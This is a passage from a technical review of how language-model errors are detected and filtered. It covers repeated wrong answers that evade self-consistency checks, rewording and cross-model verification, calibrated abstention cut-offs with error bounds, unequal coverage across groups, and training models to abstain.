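The larger model is 20 points more accurate without the filter but only 2 points more with it. Its main advantage after filtering is coverage, which is 91% compared with 70% for the smaller model.

Models of similar size can also differ greatly in how often they repeat a mistake. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered 69.9% of financial questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.1%. But Qwen gave the same wrong answer across all eight resamples for 19% of the questions, compared with 5% for Llama. Accepting only unanimous answers would therefore give 77% accuracy with Qwen and 86% with Llama, but it would keep 82% of Qwen's answers and only 36% of Llama's.

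*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a medical case study in which models with higher self-consistency were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had validated, even after controlling for benchmark performance.

### How a detector can do worse than chance

Tan and colleagues built one test set with only repeated errors and another with only inconsistent errors, and added the same number of right answers to each. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ. The probe is a small neural network that learns from labelled answers to predict errors from the model's hidden states.

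| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Trained probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning among repeated answers, falls below the chance level of 0.5. Suppose every wrong answer in a test set is perfectly stable, so its entropy is 0. A right answer can at best tie with it, which counts as half a point, and a right answer that varies at all ranks below it. If a share $s$ of the right answers is also perfectly stable, then

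$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{s}{2}.$$

With 92% of the right answers stable, the AUROC is 0.46. It can't exceed 0.5 under these assumptions, and neither can the AUROC of a flip rate. In two of the eight combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy scored above 0.5, with a maximum of 0.54. This is possible because the detector used ten samples, and an error that was the same in 15 samples can still vary in another ten.

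Semantic entropy therefore does poorly largely because of how the researchers selected the errors. The other detectors provide more useful evidence because they don't measure agreement between samples. The probe's lower score suggests that repeated errors look more like right answers even inside the model.

On a normal mixture of errors, the AUROC is an average of the two values, weighted by how common each type is. With a share $q$ of repeated errors and the same right answers in both test sets,

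$$\text{AUROC} = q \cdot 0.46 + (1-q) \cdot 0.88.$$

For the invented models above, $q$ is 25% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one, which gives 0.78 and 0.65 respectively. Semantic entropy would look much worse on the larger, better model, even though it handles each type of error equally well on both.

### Do repeated errors survive rewording?

Tan and colleagues resampled each question without rewording it, so some of the repeated errors might change under a paraphrase. The low temperature also makes answers look more stable than they are. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to sum to 1. If the model gives a wrong answer 80% of the probability and the right one 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes this to 94% and 6%. All 15 samples then repeat the wrong answer 40% of the time, compared with 3.5% at a temperature of 1.

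Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, directly compared resampling with rewording. In one example, GPT-3.5 repeatedly answered that 3691 is not prime and gave false divisors such as 7 and 13. When they asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, it correctly answered yes.

They tested this on two sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asks whether a prime number is prime, and the other asks whether any US senator has represented a given state and attended a given college. For each question, they compared a wrong answer with ten answers resampled at a temperature of 1, or with one answer to each of ten rewordings of the question. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that each method flagged.

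| Model | Primes, resampled | Primes, reworded | Senators, resampled | Senators, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.2 | 93.2 | 29.6 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4 | 38.3 | 91.1 | 18.4 | 61.6 |
| PaLM 2 | 26.9 | 90.3 | 19.2 | 66.3 |

The gap is large, but the test favours rewording in a way that may not hold in real use. The wrong answers were templates rather than the model's own mistakes, and every question in a set had the same right answer. If the rewordings made a model more inclined to call any number prime, the method would flag every wrong answer in the first set even if the model were no better at recognising primes.

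On open-ended questions, the researchers hand-labelled GPT-3.5's own answers, and the gains were much smaller. Rewording raised AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81 on HotpotQA and from 0.71 to 0.77 on Natural Questions. These figures are a better guide to what a developer can expect.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how many errors survive rewording. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, varying the question, the instruction and the decoding settings. With ten paraphrases per question, 62% of the wrong answers became right under at least one condition, and 36% stayed wrong under every condition. In the other 2%, the model was never right but expressed uncertainty at least once.

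The 36% is an upper limit on the share of stable errors, because more paraphrases could still produce a right answer, and some of these questions may receive several different wrong answers, which a filter can detect. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed the never-right errors about as often as the recoverable ones (34% and 36%), so the never-right errors were not especially hard to detect.

However, a filter would also miss many recoverable errors. Llama answered the median recoverable question correctly under only 13% of 30 paraphrases. If the other paraphrases all produce the original wrong answer, testing such a question with five paraphrases will show no change about half the time, and testing it with ten about a quarter of the time.

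Changing the instruction was more effective than adding paraphrases. When Kim and colleagues told the model it could say "I don't know", the share of errors with neither a right answer nor an expression of uncertainty fell from 36% to 4%. A developer would still have to check how often this instruction makes the model withdraw a right answer.

### Errors that survive reordered examples

For in-context learning, the most relevant test is whether errors persist when the worked examples change. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) arranged the six examples in its TruthfulQA prompt in 50 different orders. Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose the same option in all 50 for 82.9% of the questions, but its average accuracy was only 39.3%.

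These two numbers set a lower limit on stable errors. A question that the model always gets right counts fully toward its average accuracy, so at most 39.3% of the questions can be both stable and right. At least 43.5% must then be stable and wrong, which is at least 72% of the model's errors. A filter that accepts only unanimous answers would be at most 47% accurate, even with 50 calls per question.

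TruthfulQA is an extreme case because its questions target common misconceptions. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Ganesh and colleagues reordered the answer options instead. Llama-2-13B-Chat changed its answer on 60.5% of the questions, and most of the errors across their models were inconsistent. Both benchmarks are hard for these models, but a filter could catch far more errors on Med-HALT. A developer therefore can't infer the share of stable errors from accuracy alone.

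An error can also persist under one kind of perturbation and change under another. Ding (2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*) analysed results from 53 people in a graduate course who wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers per question. In 77% of GPT-4.1's results on GPQA, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those results. For 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who ran them, despite the different prompts.

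But the order of the answer options stayed the same across those prompts. In a separate test on 48 questions, Ding reordered the options, and the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same across the orders on only 56% of the questions. Some of its confident errors may therefore have depended on where an option appeared. A few questions also seem to have a wrong answer key, which makes some right answers look like stable errors.

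### Why models repeat mistakes

Tan and colleagues suggest two possible causes, misconceptions in the training data and biases from later supervised training, but test neither. Ganesh and colleagues give an example that could come from a misconception. Asked who was the first person to refuse to give up her seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement, Llama-3-8B-Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks. The correct answer in the dataset is Claudette Colvin, who refused nine months earlier but is much less famous. Rewording the question is unlikely to help if nearly every text on the subject is about Parks. Ganesh and colleagues found this explanation by searching the web, so it is plausible but untested.

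*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) provides evidence for a related cause, spurious correlations, in which a feature of the question tends to accompany an answer without making it true. In controlled experiments, these correlations produced confident errors that common detectors often missed. The errors persisted in larger models and after models were trained to decline questions.

Missing or false knowledge can't explain every stable wrong answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even when other tests show they have the correct knowledge. In classification, label bias also produces stable errors, and calibration can correct some of them.

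Step-by-step reasoning makes errors more alike too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. The weights were the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the result. The study drew eight answers per problem and calculated the probability that two random wrong answers to the same problem match:

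$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is the number that give the particular wrong answer $a$. If three of four wrong answers are "12" and the fourth is "15", $C$ is 6/12, or 0.5.

Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The problems that a model gets wrong with reasoning are probably harder, which could have distorted the results. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that produced at least two errors in both modes, and the probability rose in all nine cases with enough data.

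Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. As with larger models, a filter has fewer errors to catch, but the remaining ones are harder to find by comparing answers. The study did not reword the problems, so it doesn't show whether rewording would change these wrong answers.

### Checking answers with a second model

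Different models often make different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made repeated errors, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to repeat the same error. Tan and colleagues used this in a "cross-model probe", which works in three steps:

1. The first model answers the question, and a probe estimates the risk of error from that model's hidden states.
2. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer, and another probe estimates the risk from the verifier's hidden states.
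3. The system combines the two estimates as $(1-\lambda)s_1 + \lambda s_2$, with the weight $\lambda$ chosen on validation data.

On repeated errors from Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, this raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. Across four models and two datasets, the average gain on repeated errors was 0.06 when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.08 when the datasets differed. The verifier processes the answer only once, so the method needs much less computation than resampling. But it requires labelled training data and access to hidden states, which commercial models usually do not provide.

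A verifier's AUROC depends heavily on its size. The next table gives the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on SciQ, where the model's own probe scored 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

With the two large verifiers, almost all the gain comes from the verifier alone. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight was 1, so the system did not use the first model's probe. A developer who can run a 70-billion-parameter model might do better to have it answer the questions. The small verifiers are better evidence that a second view helps in itself, but they add only 0.01 to 0.02.

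Other methods need no labelled data or hidden states from the first model. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes measuring the probability that a second model assigns to the first model's answer, and abstaining when it is too low. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the text of answers from several models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When a model's own answers to a question were consistent, disagreement between models was higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. Adding this disagreement to the usual measure of self-consistency improved selective prediction across ten tasks with long answers.

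A second model helps only if it can answer the questions. In the SAC3 experiments, Zhang and colleagues also put the reworded questions to Guanaco-33B, an open model. Comparison with its answers flagged 94.4% of the wrong answers about primes but only 45.6% of those about senators, because Guanaco often refused to answer. On HotpotQA, using Guanaco's answers instead of GPT-3.5's raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88, but on Natural Questions it lowered AUROC from 0.77 to 0.73.

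Models from different companies can also share errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 6 of 12 cases, which is not significantly above chance. GPT-4.1 was wrong on roughly 24 of the 46 questions, so these Claude models each shared about 25% to 40% of its errors. That is well above the 9.6% in the Qwen and Llama comparison, partly because two models are more likely to match when there are only four options.

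The difference matters for the larger model in the invented example, which still has 800 right answers and 110 repeated errors after filtering. Suppose a second model confirms 85% of the right answers, and the system withholds every answer the second model doesn't confirm. If the second model shares 10% of the repeated errors, 11 remain and accuracy rises from 88% to 98%. If it shares 40%, 44 remain and accuracy rises to 94%. In both cases, the check withholds 120 right answers.

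## Choosing the cut-off and bounding the remaining error

A developer who ranks answers by a confidence score still has to choose a cut-off below which to reject them. SenSel's gains are averages over all levels of coverage, so they don't show which cut-off to choose. With enough labelled questions from the task, a developer can choose a cut-off and put an upper limit on the error rate among the answers that users see.

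### Setting a cut-off from labelled questions

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a method called CIC, for confidence-interval-based calibration. The developer first chooses two numbers. The target $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate among accepted answers, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of ending up with a cut-off that misses the target. The method then has five steps:

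1. List $K$ candidate cut-offs before looking at any results.
2. Run the system on a labelled calibration set, and record each answer's uncertainty score and whether the answer is right.
3. For each cut-off, count the accepted answers, $n$, and the wrong ones among them, $e$.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate at that cut-off.
5. Choose the most permissive cut-off whose bound is no higher than $\alpha$. If there is none, report that the target is unattainable.

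The fourth step is necessary because the observed error rate, $e/n$, may be low by luck. Dong and Shinnou offer two bounds. The Hoeffding bound adds a margin that depends only on the number of accepted answers:

$$B = \frac{e}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the binomial distribution directly. For $e < n$, it is the error rate $B$ at which $e$ or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only $\delta/K$:

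$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} B^j (1-B)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{K}.$$

Dividing $\delta$ by $K$ accounts for the $K$ cut-offs. Each bound is too low with probability at most $\delta/K$, so the probability that any of them is too low is at most $\delta$.

Suppose a developer measures the flip rate with ten rewordings. The rate can take only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so there are at most eleven cut-offs. With $\delta$ at 0.05, each bound may fail with probability 0.0045. The invented calibration set below has 1,000 questions. Of the answers, 500 have a flip rate of 0.2 or less, and 20 of those are wrong.

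| Highest flip rate accepted | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Hoeffding bound | Clopper–Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 12.5% | 6.6% |
| 0.1 | 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 11.7% | 6.6% |
| 0.2 | 500 | 20 | 4.0% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| 0.3 | 600 | 36 | 6.0% | 12.7% | 9.0% |
| 0.4 | 700 | 63 | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.2% |
| 1 (no filter) | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% |

If the target is 10%, the Clopper–Pearson bound allows a cut-off of 0.3, and the system answers 60% of the questions. On the same data, the Hoeffding bound allows no cut-off, so the system would have to abstain on every question. This is a good reason to prefer Clopper–Pearson.

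No cut-off meets a 5% error target under either bound, although three have observed error rates of 4% or less. More labelled questions could help. The Clopper–Pearson bound falls below 5% with a little over 3,000 accepted answers if the observed error rate is 4%, and with 106 if there are no observed errors. But extra labels only bring the bound closer to the true error rate, and stable errors keep that rate above zero at every flip-rate cut-off.

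A guarantee needs hundreds or thousands of labelled questions, so SenSel loses much of its advantage of needing very few.

### Error and coverage in practice

Dong and Shinnou tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, and on TriviaQA. They used semantic entropy over ten samples per question as the score. They split each dataset in half 100 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. The table gives average error and coverage for four of the models on CommonsenseQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

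| Model | Error without a filter | Target 5%: error, coverage | Target 10%: error, coverage | Target 20%: error, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 4.4%, 66% | 9.2%, 87% | 16.8%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 4.3%, 57% | 9.2%, 77% | 19.2%, 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 4.1%, 39% | 9.0%, 61% | 19.0%, 87% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 5.5%, 4% | 7.1%, 13% | 18.5%, 65% |

The average error is below the target in every case except Vicuna-13B with a 5% target. There, 86 of the 100 splits produced no cut-off, and the other 14 averaged 5.5% error. This is compatible with the guarantee, which limits how often a bad cut-off appears among all splits. When the target is barely attainable, the few calibration sets that produce a cut-off are likely to be ones where the error is low by chance. A developer who gets a cut-off after several failed attempts has less reason to trust it.

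The choice of bound also affected how often a cut-off could be found. For Qwen2.5-7B at the 5% target, the Hoeffding bound yielded no cut-off in 89 of 100 splits, while the Clopper–Pearson bound yielded one in every split.

### Why any score works, and what a poor one costs

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the score, so it would hold for a flip rate, a stated probability or a random number. With random numbers, though, the error rate in the example above would be about 20% at every cut-off, so a 10% target could almost never be met.

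*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports results for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, using cut-offs calibrated with a 10% target. The system answered 84.9% of the questions when the score came from the probability of the chosen option, and 5.0% when it came from a simple classifier trained to predict correctness.

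The guarantee also depends on which error rate the method controls. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) calibrate a cut-off on a consistency score for programs. The model writes many programs for a task, the system groups those that produce identical outputs on test inputs, and it refuses the task if no group is large enough. But their risk measure counts a refused task as zero risk and averages over all tasks. A system that accepts 20% of tasks and fails on 40% of those has an average risk of 8%, which meets a 10% target even though 40% of the answers users see are wrong. Dong and Shinnou divide by the number of accepted answers, so their bound applies to the accuracy users see.

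### What breaks the guarantee

The proof requires that the calibration questions and later questions come from the same source and that the system does not change. For a flip rate, the system includes the model, the worked examples, the rewording method and the number of rewordings.

A modest change in the mix of questions can break the guarantee. In the ARC-Challenge experiments, the researchers calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and tested on a set in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B. They had defined difficulty by the same score that the filter used, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they defined it by another model's score, the error rate still exceeded the target in 31% to 39% of trials.

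*Conformal Selective Acting (2026)* tested methods on streams of medical exam questions whose difficulty changed over time. Two methods that calibrate a cut-off in advance exceeded the 20% target in all ten runs. The paper's own method, designed to stay within the target at every point in a stream, did so in every run.

A cut-off from another dataset can also be too strict. Llama-3.1-8B answered 70% of the ARC-Challenge questions with a cut-off calibrated on that dataset, but only 29% with one calibrated on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice set. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered none with the MMLU-Pro cut-off. Zhou and colleagues report that their rules transferred well between datasets of programming tasks, so the drop in questions answered depends on how similar the tasks are.

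Changing the prompt can raise the error rate as much as changing the questions. When the researchers kept Qwen3-4B's cut-off but switched to a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate rose to 20.3%, twice the target. Recalibrating on the new template lowered it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. The cut-off needed no adjustment for a template with more formal wording.

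A new model version also changes the scores. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration (2026)* recommends recalibrating on fresh data from the updated system. *Continual Calibration (2026)* studied the related guarantee that a set of candidate answers contains the right one. After further training, the old threshold could fail badly, while a recalibrated one worked for the same model. According to the paper, this failure can come before any collapse in accuracy, so monitoring accuracy alone may not reveal it.

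Recalibration restores the limit on error but not the coverage. After Gemma-3-4B was compressed to 4-bit precision and recalibrated, its average error on ARC-Challenge stayed below 10%, but its coverage fell from 29% to 6%.

Trying many cut-offs without a correction is a subtler problem, because it can arise even when the questions and the model stay the same. The most permissive cut-off that passes is often one whose calibration errors were low by chance. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct an exact example with 25 calibration answers and a 20% target. The rule they examine accepts the largest cut-off with at least one fewer calibration error than the target allows. The true error rate averages 20.8%, slightly above the target, so a safety margin on the calibration set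 is not always sufficient.

Dong and Shinnou leave out the correction in their experiments, using $\delta$ where their theorem requires $\delta/K$. They justify this by citing fixed-sequence testing, which needs no correction if the procedure tests the cut-offs in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their published algorithm continues past failures and keeps the last cut-off that passes. The theorem doesn't cover this version, although the average errors in their tests were mostly below the targets.

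The effect may also explain why, before any change in the questions, a single cut-off missed the target on ARC-Challenge in 9% to 11% of trials instead of the intended 5%. The researchers chose among 100 cut-offs without correcting for that number. This is a more likely cause than the small calibration set they blame, because the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for any sample size. Chance variation in the test questions probably contributed too.

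Strict guarantees can reduce coverage a lot. Wang and colleagues certify one safe cut-off on separate labelled data and search only a limited distance beyond it. On CommonsenseQA with a 20% error target, the better version of their method answered 78% of the questions with Qwen2.5-32B, at an error rate of 7.8%. Answering almost all of them would have given an error rate of 16%, still within the target. Versions of Learn Then Test, an established method for testing candidate cut-offs, had higher coverage in 51 of 60 comparisons.

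### Who loses answers

A limit on the average error rate allows large differences between groups. On ARC-Challenge, the single cut-off usually kept the overall error rate within the 10% target, but the error rate in the worst-affected difficulty group exceeded 10% in 70% to 96% of trials.

The researchers set a separate cut-off for each group and correct for the number of groups. For Qwen3-4B, this lowered the share of trials that missed the overall target from 11% to 0%, but it also lowered coverage from 85% to 48%. A single cut-off made equally strict protected the groups about as well, so most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. Separate cut-offs also require enough labelled questions from each group, which are hardest to get for small groups.

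Groups with the same error rate can still be served unequally, because a group whose questions are harder for the model will receive fewer answers. *Unequal Uncertainty (2025)* cites research showing that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups. Abstention can then widen differences in accuracy between groups, and may even lower accuracy for those that already had the worst results.

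*Who Gets Counted? (2026)* measured the effect on people, using tools that infer voters' race or ethnicity from their names. Claude Haiku labelled 50.5% of all voters but only 25.0% of Black voters. The researchers then restricted pyethnicity, a specialised classifier, to its most confident cases so that it matched Haiku's overall coverage. It was 94.1% accurate but labelled only 29.4% of Black voters. Black voters had about half their true share among the voters Haiku labelled, so any estimate of the population's make-up from those labels would start from an unrepresentative sample, and high accuracy on the labelled voters would not reveal the problem.

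None of these tests used a flip rate. A flip rate could have a similar effect if rewording changes the model's answers more often for some groups, for example because their questions use a dialect that the model handles poorly. A developer can check for this by comparing coverage between groups, which requires group labels but not correct answers.

### Why a filter falls short of a perfect one

Calibration finds a safe cut-off for a given score, but it doesn't explain why coverage is low. Rabanser and Papernot address this by analysing the gap $\Delta(c)$ between a perfect score's accuracy and the actual filter's accuracy at coverage $c$. In the invented calibration set, the gap at 60% coverage is six points.

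They show that the measured gap is, with high probability, no larger than the sum of five terms:

$$\hat{\Delta}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

| Term | Source of the shortfall | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Questions whose correct label is inherently unpredictable | Cleaner or repeated labels can reduce labelling noise, but real ambiguity remains |
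| Approximation error | The model gets questions wrong that have a clear answer | A more capable model |
| Ranking error | The score places likely errors ahead of likely right answers | A better score |
| Statistical noise | Chance variation in a limited set of test questions | More labelled questions |
| Residual error | Imperfect training, or a change in the kind of questions | Better training, or adaptation to the new questions |

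A stable error adds to the ranking term when its flip rate ranks it among the safest answers. Ties between flip rates also add to the gap, but Rabanser and Papernot treat coarse scores as a minor source of error.

The sum of the five terms is an upper limit on the gap, not a breakdown of it into separate shares. One change can affect several terms. For instance, a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and may also rank its answers better.

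Most of Rabanser and Papernot's experiments use images, but an appendix covers the Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters. The prompts contain 25 worked examples for ARC-Challenge and five for MMLU, so these are tests of in-context learning. The confidence score is the model's highest probability for the first word or symbol of the answer. The table gives the gap averaged over all levels of coverage.

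| Model | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge gap | MMLU accuracy | MMLU gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.2% | 11.4 points | 59.6% | 10.7 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 9.1 points | 74.5% | 8.2 points |

The larger model was about 13 to 15 points more accurate, but its gap was only about 2.4 points smaller, so improving the model does not remove the need for a better score.

To study noise, they compared quarters of the MMLU questions for the smaller model. The average gap was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter and 31.6 on the noisiest. They attribute the difference to Bayes noise. But they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed, so clear but difficult questions could also fall in the noisiest quarter. Some of the difference may therefore be approximation or ranking error.

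They also compared ways to score confidence on the same model. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged, as in their image experiments. Combining five separately fine-tuned copies of the model reduced both the calibration error and the gap. Rewording the prompt also produces several predictions and takes less compute, but they did not test it.

### Training a model to abstain

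A developer can also train the model to decline questions, which removes the external cut-off. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared this approach with filtering. Training fixes the model's coverage at roughly one level, so they adjusted each filter to match that coverage before comparing error rates.

They split the error rate at coverage $c$ into the effect of better answers and the effect of better choices about what to withhold:

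$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate without abstention. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrects, divided by the number of answered questions. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 500, including 250 of the wrong ones. The error rate on the answered questions is 0.6 − 0 − 0.5, or 10%. If training also corrects 20 of the remaining errors, $G_{\text{ans}}$ is 0.04 and the error rate falls to 6%.

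TruthRL, a method that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones more than abstentions, owed its lower error rate to better answers. It chose which questions to leave unanswered about as well as a filter based on semantic entropy. On average, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL left unanswered were ones the original model got wrong, compared with 84.6% for the filter.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and added a filter afterwards, a combination they call TAPS. The table shows average error rates across three models and three sets of factual questions. The filter in the last column is a trained probe.

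| Abstention training method | Its error rate | Original model with semantic entropy filter | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

Each row uses the coverage of the method in its first column, so the rows aren't comparable. TAPS's advantage over TruthRL is small and inconsistent. TAPS had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons across three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining.

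The clearer benefit of TAPS is that a developer can choose almost any coverage by moving the cut-off. By contrast, retraining TruthRL with different rewards changed its coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, for example, coverage stayed between 77% and 79%.

Zhang and colleagues chose their cut-offs to match coverage, so their results include no upper limit on error. A developer could add one using the method Dong and Shinnou describe, but would have to calibrate the cut-off after the accuracy training, which often weakened the models' own confidence signals. A cut-off set on the original model would no longer be valid.
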